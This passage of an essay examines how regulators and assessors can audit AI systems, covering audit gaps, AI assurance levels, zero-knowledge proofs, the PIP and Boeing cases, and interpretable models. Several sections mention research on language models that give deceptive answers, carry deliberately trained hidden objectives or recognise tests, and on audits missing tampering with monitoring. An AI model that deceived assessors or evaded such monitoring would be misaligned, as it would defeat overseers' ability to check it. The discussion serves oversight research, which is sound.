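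Seth and Sankarapu use "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law requires and the access independent assessors have. They coded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks by colour. Green means there is no gap, amber means special access arrangements could close it, and red means assessors do not yet have the necessary access at any scale. Their full table has three red entries, 16 amber ones, one split between green and amber (Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify) and one without a colour. (In their text they mention four red entries, apparently because they count one twice.) The red entries are the AI Act's rules on human oversight and conformity assessment, California's SB 53 on the most capable AI models, and SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. They also object that Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight,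 sets no fidelity threshold.

The coding is weaker than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts, and the colours don't quite follow their own definition, which depends on the evidence a law accepts. They say SB 53 accepts companies' reports based on tests and documents. Outside assessors often have that level of access, which would make SB 53 green under the definition, but Seth and Sankarapu coded it red because they think the claims in those reports need deeper evidence. The colours are therefore better read as informed opinions about what regulators should ask for. Seth and Sankarapu both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company. They acknowledge that many regulators deliberately ask for a good process because nobody can verify the outcome completely.

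Their main argument doesn't depend on the colours, and it is sound for models that can recognise a test. The X-ray network is unlikely to recognise one. The greater danger with such a tool is that it responds to something nobody thought to include in the test.

### Would access to the internals close the gap?

Seth and Sankarapu want assessors to also use evidence from inside the model. One source of such evidence is the linear probe, a simple classifier that engineers train to recognise a concept from the model's activations. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of a language model's deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. An assessor could use it to decide which answers to investigate.

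However, the researchers knew which kind of deception to look for. An engineer could train a probe on the X-ray network to detect metal letters, but not to detect a mark that nobody knows about. The mark might also leave no trace in the activations until someone submits an image that contains it. A clean probe result is therefore open to much the same doubt as clean outputs.

They also cite an exercise in which teams searched for an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Teams with tools for examining the internals clearly did better than a team without access to the training data, but because that team lacked the data, the comparison does not show how much the internals contributed. Other studies they cite are less encouraging. Networks can store more concepts than they have units, so the concepts overlap, and one popular method for separating them has done worse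 than simple probes.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods cannot yet close the gap on their own, and they propose a voluntary trial. A company would submit three kinds of evidence for a claim about its model:

- a probe for the relevant concept
- the results of activation patching, in which engineers replace part of the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

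In the proposed trial, an outside assessor would reproduce the results on secure hardware, apply minimum scores fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Its proposers consider the trial feasible today for small and medium-sized models, but not in full for the largest.

The trial would be worthwhile, but it would accept only claims that a model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to help make biological weapons. Output tests can already support much of such a claim. A claim that a model has no unknown objective doesn't fit this format, so the trial wouldn't address the hardest part of the gap. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the trial fails, regulators should narrow the claims they ask companies to support. Regulators could start now by naming the properties they want to rule out, such as any effect of the word "portable" on the score.

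Access to a model's internals is more clearly useful for checking explanations. A gradient map is computed from them, so an assessor with access can recompute the map and test it directly.

### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

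| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with outputs from several versions and some documents | Failures that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial internals, internal records and many interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
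| AAL-3 | Several years, with full weights, training data and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

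In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible. Many of these researchers work for AI assessment organisations that would get more business if companies adopted the proposal. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

The scale is also useful for ordinary products. If a notified body reads the X-ray maker's test reports and accepts them, its work resembles AAL-1. If it reruns a sample of the tests and confirms that hospitals receive the version it tested, its work comes closer to AAL-2. The hospital would want to know which the body did, but Annex VII doesn't expressly require this information on the certificate.

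The higher levels differ from the lower ones mostly in how well an audit can detect a company that lies. That is little help when an honest maker wrongly believes a heat map is faithful.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

Makers are reluctant to hand over weights because an assessor might leak them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the handover. It lets one party convince another that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a framework for using such proofs in audits. An assessor could apply the technique to the X-ray tool roughly as follows:

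1. The maker publishes a commitment to version 3.1, which is a short code computed from its weights. The maker cannot swap the weights later without the code ceasing to match, and nobody can work out the weights from the code.
2. Software rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications. Other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, become look-ups in a fixed table.
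3. The assessor supplies 2,000 test images, and the maker runs the model on them.
4. The maker's software produces a proof that it knows weights w that match the commitment and satisfy C(x, w) = y. Here C is the series of operations, x the images and y the scores.
5. The assessor's software checks the proof without seeing w.

The check can be much shorter than the computation because the maker's software encodes all the intermediate results as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false one will almost certainly fail a check at a random point. If the degree is one million and there are 10^76 points to choose from, a false polynomial passes with probability at most 1 in 10^70.

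The assessor can then be confident that version 3.1 produced those scores, even if the maker is dishonest. Credit agencies could use the same technique. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet could have committed to its formula in advance and proved to CK that this formula had produced her score.

However, a proof covers only the computation that someone chose. If the 2,000 images include no children, even a perfect proof provides no evidence about children. Similarly, the maker could prove that it ran a heat map method correctly on the committed model, but the map could still be unfaithful. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat the proofs as evidence that auditors must assess against the legal requirements.

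A proof about version 3.1 of a model doesn't show that a hospital uses that version, unless the maker also proves that results from daily use came from it. Proving every result would take a lot of computation, so some researchers propose proving a random sample. If the maker had to prove a random 1% of results and secretly used another model for 300 results, the chance that the sample included at least one of those 300 would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that certifies which program it ran, also takes less computation, but the assessor has to trust the hardware. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs are best suited to audits on request.

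### The PIP breast implants

Powers of access achieve little if the assessor doesn't use them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, and its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the manufacturer between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010, the French authorities found that PIP had used industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

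The Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to act with due diligence and, if there was evidence that a device might not comply, take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. National law determines whether those people can claim damages from a notified body.

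Under this standard, a body that examines only what the maker has prepared may never find evidence of a problem. EU lawmakers have since tightened the rules for medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, and this requirement will apply to the maker of the X-ray tool. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits and access to the provider's premises, but it doesn't mention unannounced visits.

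For software, the equivalent of reading the invoices is to compare the digital fingerprint of the model in a hospital with the fingerprint recorded in the technical documentation. If the hospital runs its own copy, this takes minutes and doesn't expose the weights. The comparison would reveal whether the maker had certified one model and delivered another, though it would not detect a bad heat map.

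### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. They also cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected. In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

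TÜV Rheinland was a separate company from the manufacturer, PIP, but examined little. Boeing's representatives knew the aircraft well, but their careers depended on the company. An AI company that assesses its own recruitment tool under internal control is closer to Boeing's position, except that its staff have no formal duty to represent the authority. Neither disaster proves that payment by the manufacturer was the cause, since PIP's managers deliberately deceived their inspectors and the FAA had approved the delegation to Boeing. But in both cases, the manufacturer paid the people doing the checks, which gave them a reason to be less thorough.

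### Should the provider pay?

Under Annex VII, the provider chooses which notified body to apply to and pays its fees. There are good reasons to use private assessors. A testing company can spread the cost of specialists and equipment over many clients, while a government may struggle to match private salaries. UL, an American testing organisation, has its mark on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They estimate that only a few hundred full-time staff at specialised organisations assess the most capable AI systems, so a state monopoly could mean long delays.

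Jacobs and colleagues explain that each EU country has a single non-profit accreditation body, with public authority, that assesses and monitors these companies. For work under Annex VII, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products, to the one for auditing management systems, because the assessor must also judge the technical documentation. This should exclude assessors who understand only paperwork. However, an accreditation body cannot easily check whether an assessor is competent to test heat maps, because there is no agreed test.

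Liability also gives providers and notified bodies a reason to be careful. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a CE mark doesn't protect a provider from claims over a defective product. A notified body may also have to pay damages if national law allows it. The directive in the PIP case required notified bodies to carry insurance unless the state took on the liability. Patients would still have to show that the body had failed in its duties, which is difficult if the law doesn't specify what the body should have tested.

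These arguments justify private assessment, but not necessarily letting the provider choose and pay the assessor. Proposed rules for AI evaluations forbid fees that depend on the result, but an assessor may still worry about losing the next contract, and a provider can look for a lenient assessor. Brundage and colleagues list other funding sources, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well each works.

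The best evidence probably comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, the regulator instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. The auditors could also measure pollution with an instrument, and no comparable instrument exists for heat maps. The EU could still try a similar arrangement for the X-ray tool's accuracy tests if enough notified bodies qualify to assess AI on medical images. Makers would pay into a common fund, and the authorities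 would choose the notified body.

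## Design-by-regulation: whether rules should require explainable systems

Even an assessor whom the authorities choose and pay needs a requirement to check. Lawmakers can supply one through design-by-regulation, which means writing a property into law or standards so that developers must build it in. This works well for seat belts, because a belt that holds in a crash test also does what lawmakers wanted. But an explanation can meet the written requirement and still not do what lawmakers wanted, since lawmakers, standards writers and engineers may each mean something different by "interpretable".

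### From a duty to a screenshot

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the hospital must be able to interpret the X-ray tool's output. A committee then has to turn this duty into a clause of a standard. The European draft on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to discuss X-rays. Suppose it contained the invented clause below. The maker adds a heat map to comply, and an engineer puts a screenshot in the technical documentation.

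| Step | For the X-ray tool | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Duty in the law | The hospital can interpret the score and use it appropriately | Whether "interpret" means knowing what a score of 0.83 stands for or knowing what produced it |
| Clause in a standard | "The system shall provide information that helps users to interpret each output" | Whether doctors actually understand the output |
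| Design feature | A heat map next to each score | Whether the information is true of the model |
| Evidence in the file | A screenshot of one heat map | Whether the map is any good on other patients |

The assessor can compare the screenshot with the clause, see that the tool provides information, and accept it without anyone in this chain being dishonest.

The European Commission explained in February 2026 how it will review standards for the AI Act. According to its checklist, tests should be reproducible, requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence, and a standard should neither leave room for arbitrary choices nor interpret the law. These criteria make sense for most products, but here they could favour the wrong test, because two assessors will always agree that a heat map is on the screen but may disagree about whether it is faithful. If neither the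 law nor the standard defines "interpret", the system's maker will decide what it means.

A better clause would require the provider to state what it claims each explanation shows about the output, and to report a test of that claim. For example, the provider might claim that the highlighted regions of an X-ray influence the score more than the rest of the image does. The file would then contain results from 1,000 edited X-rays instead of a screenshot.

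### Design, process or result

A regulator could prescribe the design, for example by requiring every tool that reads X-rays to display a heat map. Such a rule is easy to check but goes out of date. If regulators had adopted it in 2016, makers could have complied by using Guided Backpropagation. In 2018, researchers showed that this method produces much the same map whether the network is trained or has random weights.

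A regulator could instead prescribe the process, requiring the provider to work out how its explanations might mislead people, plan tests, keep records and correct faults. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour this approach, called management-based regulation, for AI in general. They argue that AI is too varied for fixed rules, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' summary in *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). They compare fixed rules to guardrails and management-based regulation to a leash, which allows movement but protects others only if a person holds it firmly. This condition is the weak point for explanations, because a company may follow its procedure perfectly even if following it doesn't reveal whether a heat map is good or bad.

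The last option is to prescribe a measured result and let the provider choose the method. Where a suitable measure exists, this is the strongest kind of rule, because the assessor can rerun the measurement. However, there is no general measure of faithfulness. If a regulator prescribed a measure anyway, providers could tune their systems to it. For example, a heat map method tuned to do well when the assessor covers patches of an image with black might do no better than an untuned one if the assessor used any other cover.

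Explanations therefore seem to need both a process rule and a result rule. The process rule can make the provider decide what its explanation claims, justify that choice and look for likely failures. The result rule can then require a measured outcome for each claim. Prescribing the design is easiest to justify for a more radical rule that would require a model people can understand without a separate explanation.

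### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for such models. A model is interpretable by construction if its developers have restricted its form so that people can follow how it reaches an output. Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is

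- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, the commercial software that American courts use, which needs more than 130 inputs.

Software found these rules by searching for the model f that minimises

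share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy the developer will give up to save one rule. Suppose a list of five rules is wrong 14% of the time and a list of 20 rules is wrong 11% of the time. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19 and 0.11 + 0.20 = 0.31, so the software prefers the short list. If λ is 0.001, they are 0.145 and 0.13, and it prefers the long one. An assessor could ask the developer to justify λ, which is a clearer question than whether a model is "sufficiently transparent".

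Rudin's argument for regulation has four premises:

1. A separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful.
2. An interpretable model is often just as accurate.
3. People can find and dispute errors more easily in an interpretable model.
4. Companies have little reason to build one, because they profit from keeping models secret.

### Testing the premises

Rudin supports the premise about faithfulness by arguing that an explanation that matched the black box completely would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation can also predict the black box's outputs well while using different features. Rudin believes this happened when ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. The journalists built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, but COMPAS itself may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. This objection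 is strong against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against narrow ones. For example, "Removing the word 'portable' does not change this score" can be entirely true without describing the rest of the network.

Rudin limits the claim about accuracy mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of prior offences. The COMPAS comparison does not show that three rules can match a modern neural network, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without machine learning. Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York is more relevant. Different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on fixed data, while interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions by more than 1%. Rudin had never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. That is one researcher's experience, though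 it covers medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance.

Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images and that deep learning has brought major gains there, but thinks some interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. One approach is case-based reasoning, in which the X-ray tool might report that a patch of Mrs Smith's lung resembles a patch from an earlier patient with pneumonia. A doctor could compare the two patches, but a neural network would probably still compute the resemblance, and it might find the images similar because both came from a portable machine. The doctor would learn which case the tool used but not why the tool judged it similar.

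The premise is weakest for language models. No short list of rules can produce a rationale from an X-ray and a patient record, and a reasoning trace doesn't make the model's calculation readable. Developers can usefully train a model to make particular attributions easier to test, but people still can't follow the whole model.

The premise about errors holds up well for small models. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% for a form with three entries. Not every mistake changes the result, but a defendant can check three entries without help. The incentives are also much as Rudin describes. A company can't easily charge a licence fee for three rules that anyone can copy, and it doesn't bear the harm when a wrong score adds months to a defendant's prison sentence.

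Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. But a provider can't prove that no such model exists, and a test on a few hundred people often can't distinguish an accuracy of 90% from one of 89%. Rudin's weaker proposal, which is more practical, would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An assessor could rerun both models on the same test data. A company might not try very hard with the model it doesn't want to sell, but competitors and researchers could embarrass it by building a better one. A simple model might well be good enough for a recruitment tool, though probably not for the X-ray tool.

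### Certification based on understanding

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, would keep the black box but certify it on more than its performance. They want assessors to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", much as an engineer inspects a bridge's structure as well as loading it with lorries. They expect a model that relies on real mechanisms to cope better with new conditions than one that relies on coincidences in its data. An assessor would gather three kinds of evidence:

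- whether explanations of the model agree with physical laws and other established knowledge
- whether they remain stable when conditions become unusual or extreme
- whether they contradict one another, which may be a sign that the model is uncertain.

A model's mechanism plausibly affects how well it works under new conditions. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals did worse on images from elsewhere, and a test that found this shortcut would have revealed the risk before anyone collected new data. But the argument also requires a reliable way to identify the mechanism. Vinuesa and colleagues rely largely on SHAP and saliency maps, both of which can misidentify it. They acknowledge that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation. Until that validation exists, an assessor who certifies a model on the strength of its explanations has to check two uncertain things, the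 model and the explanations.

The proposal also works better in some fields than in others. It comes from three engineers, whose field has laws to check against. If a model of air flowing through a pipe has more air leaving than entering, the assessor can see from the output, without an explanation, that something is wrong. For chest X-rays, the assessor has only looser knowledge, such as the fact that pneumonia occurs in the lungs. A heat map confined to the lungs would agree with that whether or not it was faithful. For a language model that answers questions on any subject, it is hard to say what established knowledge the assessor would check against.

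Unlike Rudin, Vinuesa and colleagues think that black boxes are more accurate than interpretable substitutes. They also favour standards for each field over universal measures of interpretability. Separate standards suit subjects as different as pipes, lungs and text.

### The case for putting accuracy first

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should not require explanations from AI systems if the evidence of their performance is good enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for half a century without being sure how it works. In London's view, medical knowledge of causes is so incomplete that careful testing is usually a better guide than theory.

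Persuasive theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would keep cancer from returning. Trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who did not. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If the X-ray tool finds 92% of pneumonias and an interpretable one finds 88%, choosing the second means missing 40 more of every 1,000 pneumonias.

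London still wanted authorities to restrict each system to the tasks it has been validated for, compare it with normal care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it. Many AI devices reach the market without public evidence of that quality, so "accuracy first" often sets a standard that products don't yet meet. Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a network that reads X-rays may perform worse when a hospital buys a new scanner, whereas aspirin remains the same molecule.

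London and his critics draw different lessons from a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and adjust the weight for asthma.

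London replied that the network was right about the risk under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it for a decision nobody had validated. That is correct, but it doesn't help much in finding the mistake. A test on past patients would have confirmed the network's accuracy, since those patients did receive intensive care. A trial of the actual decision might have revealed the problem, but patients might have died in it. Anyone who read the simpler model could have noticed the odd weight in minutes. London's warning that people mistake such weights for causes is fair, and a doctor who concluded that asthma protects against pneumonia would be making that error. Still, for tabular data of this kind, the case seems to favour Rudin.

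*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies to London on practical grounds, arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. Suppose doctors alone find 80% of pneumonias. If half of them use the black box that finds 92% and the rest ignore it, together they find 86%. If nine in ten use the interpretable tool that finds 88%, they find 87.2%. The result depends on how many doctors use each tool, which needs to be measured.

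Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce the model's reasoning, but argue that they can still improve doctors' working understanding of the model and the combined accuracy of doctor and AI. Trials with doctors have so far produced mixed evidence for these benefits. Boris Babic and colleagues are more sceptical of requiring explanations. In a passage quoted by the health-care news site HealthExec, they point out that the decision is still based on the opaque model even when a simpler model explains it.

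Blackman and a colleague reviewed the debate and found the arguments against black boxes compelling when the system acts autonomously, but not for all medical AI. This distinction is sensible, provided that the doctor actually makes an independent judgement. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) see limits in both accuracy alone and explanations of each output. They propose institutional explanations, which give professionals reasons to rely on a system in a particular setting. For the X-ray tool, these might cover how the maker tested it, on whom, and who investigates its errors, most of which an assessor can already verify.

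### When people want to contest a decision

London's argument concerns medicine, where doctor and patient usually want the same thing and a later test can often show who was right. A company that rejects a job applicant has different interests from the applicant, and nobody finds out how well she would have done the job. A tool that is right about 90% of applicants does not help her if it misread her employment dates. She needs to know which facts counted so that she can correct any errors or argue that some facts should not have counted. An accurate prediction can also be unlawful, for example if the tool uses a postcode as a substitute for ethnicity.

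If the tool used a short list of rules, the job applicant could see that it requires two years' experience and point to the job it overlooked. The company might instead use a black box and tell her that she would have passed with one more year. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person and may not be the easiest one for her to make. But they can be tested, as in the Austrian credit case.

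Rudin observed that European law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be faithful to the model. The Court of Justice has since partly clarified this for fully automated decisions by requiring an account of the procedure "actually applied".

These arguments support different rules for different systems. People have most reason to contest decisions in areas such as recruitment and credit, where the data are often tabular and an interpretable model is most likely to be good enough. Regulators could reasonably require providers in these areas to publish a comparison of their system with an interpretable model, and to justify choosing a black box. For diagnosis from images, it makes more sense to require strong clinical evidence first and to test the particular claim in any explanation.

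### Who writes the detail

In the EU, much of the work of turning such a policy into clauses and tests falls to two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, through their joint committee for AI, JTC 21. The Commission defends this arrangement mainly by arguing that the work needs technical specialists, and that the resulting standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and other groups. It also considers it reasonable for companies to take an active part because they are the main users of standards. Standards are also easier to revise than statutes, which matters for explanations because researchers keep finding faults in accepted tests.

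So far, speed has not been much of an advantage. The committee has completed only one of the requested standards in more than three years, though first drafts take longer than revisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks lawmakers merely bought themselves time by postponing the high-risk duties. In its February reply, the Commission wrote that it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gap, but had no plans at that stage to write common specifications itself.

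In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained about JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that large technology companies dominate the committee, and that the public cannot see the committee's minutes or whom its members represent. The European Commission (2025) had told the group in January that the Commission was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce, only for deciding whether to endorse it.

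The Commission later gave the Ombudsman a fuller account. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers but don't draft the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has endorsed it. The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the survey results are on an internal platform, the membership list omits professional affiliations, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. As a result, outsiders can't check the figure, and the Commission apparently can't either.

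The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful. But she stressed that procedures that shape how EU law works should be transparent, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to make their procedures more open. The headline of her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, reflects only the critical part of the decision.

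In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman noted in April that the court did not decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it does not, because drafts have no legal effect and disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

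Outsiders can comment on drafts during a public enquiry. In Germany, the enquiry on the human oversight draft ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, and the national standards body sells the text from €105.20, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A patients' group could have used the enquiry to ask for tests with doctors. But without the committee's minutes, the group could not know whether the committee had already considered such tests, who had opposed them, or whether the objection was technical or about cost.

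This matters more for explanations than for most technical details. Engineers can measure how a heat map responds when someone edits an image, but choosing what "interpretable" should mean is partly a decision about what patients are owed. It could mean that the map is faithful, that doctors find it clear, or that they catch more errors with it. The standards bodies could publish their reasons for each clause on explanations without disclosing who said what. An assessor given a screenshot as evidence would then know the purpose of the clause and could ask for better evidence.
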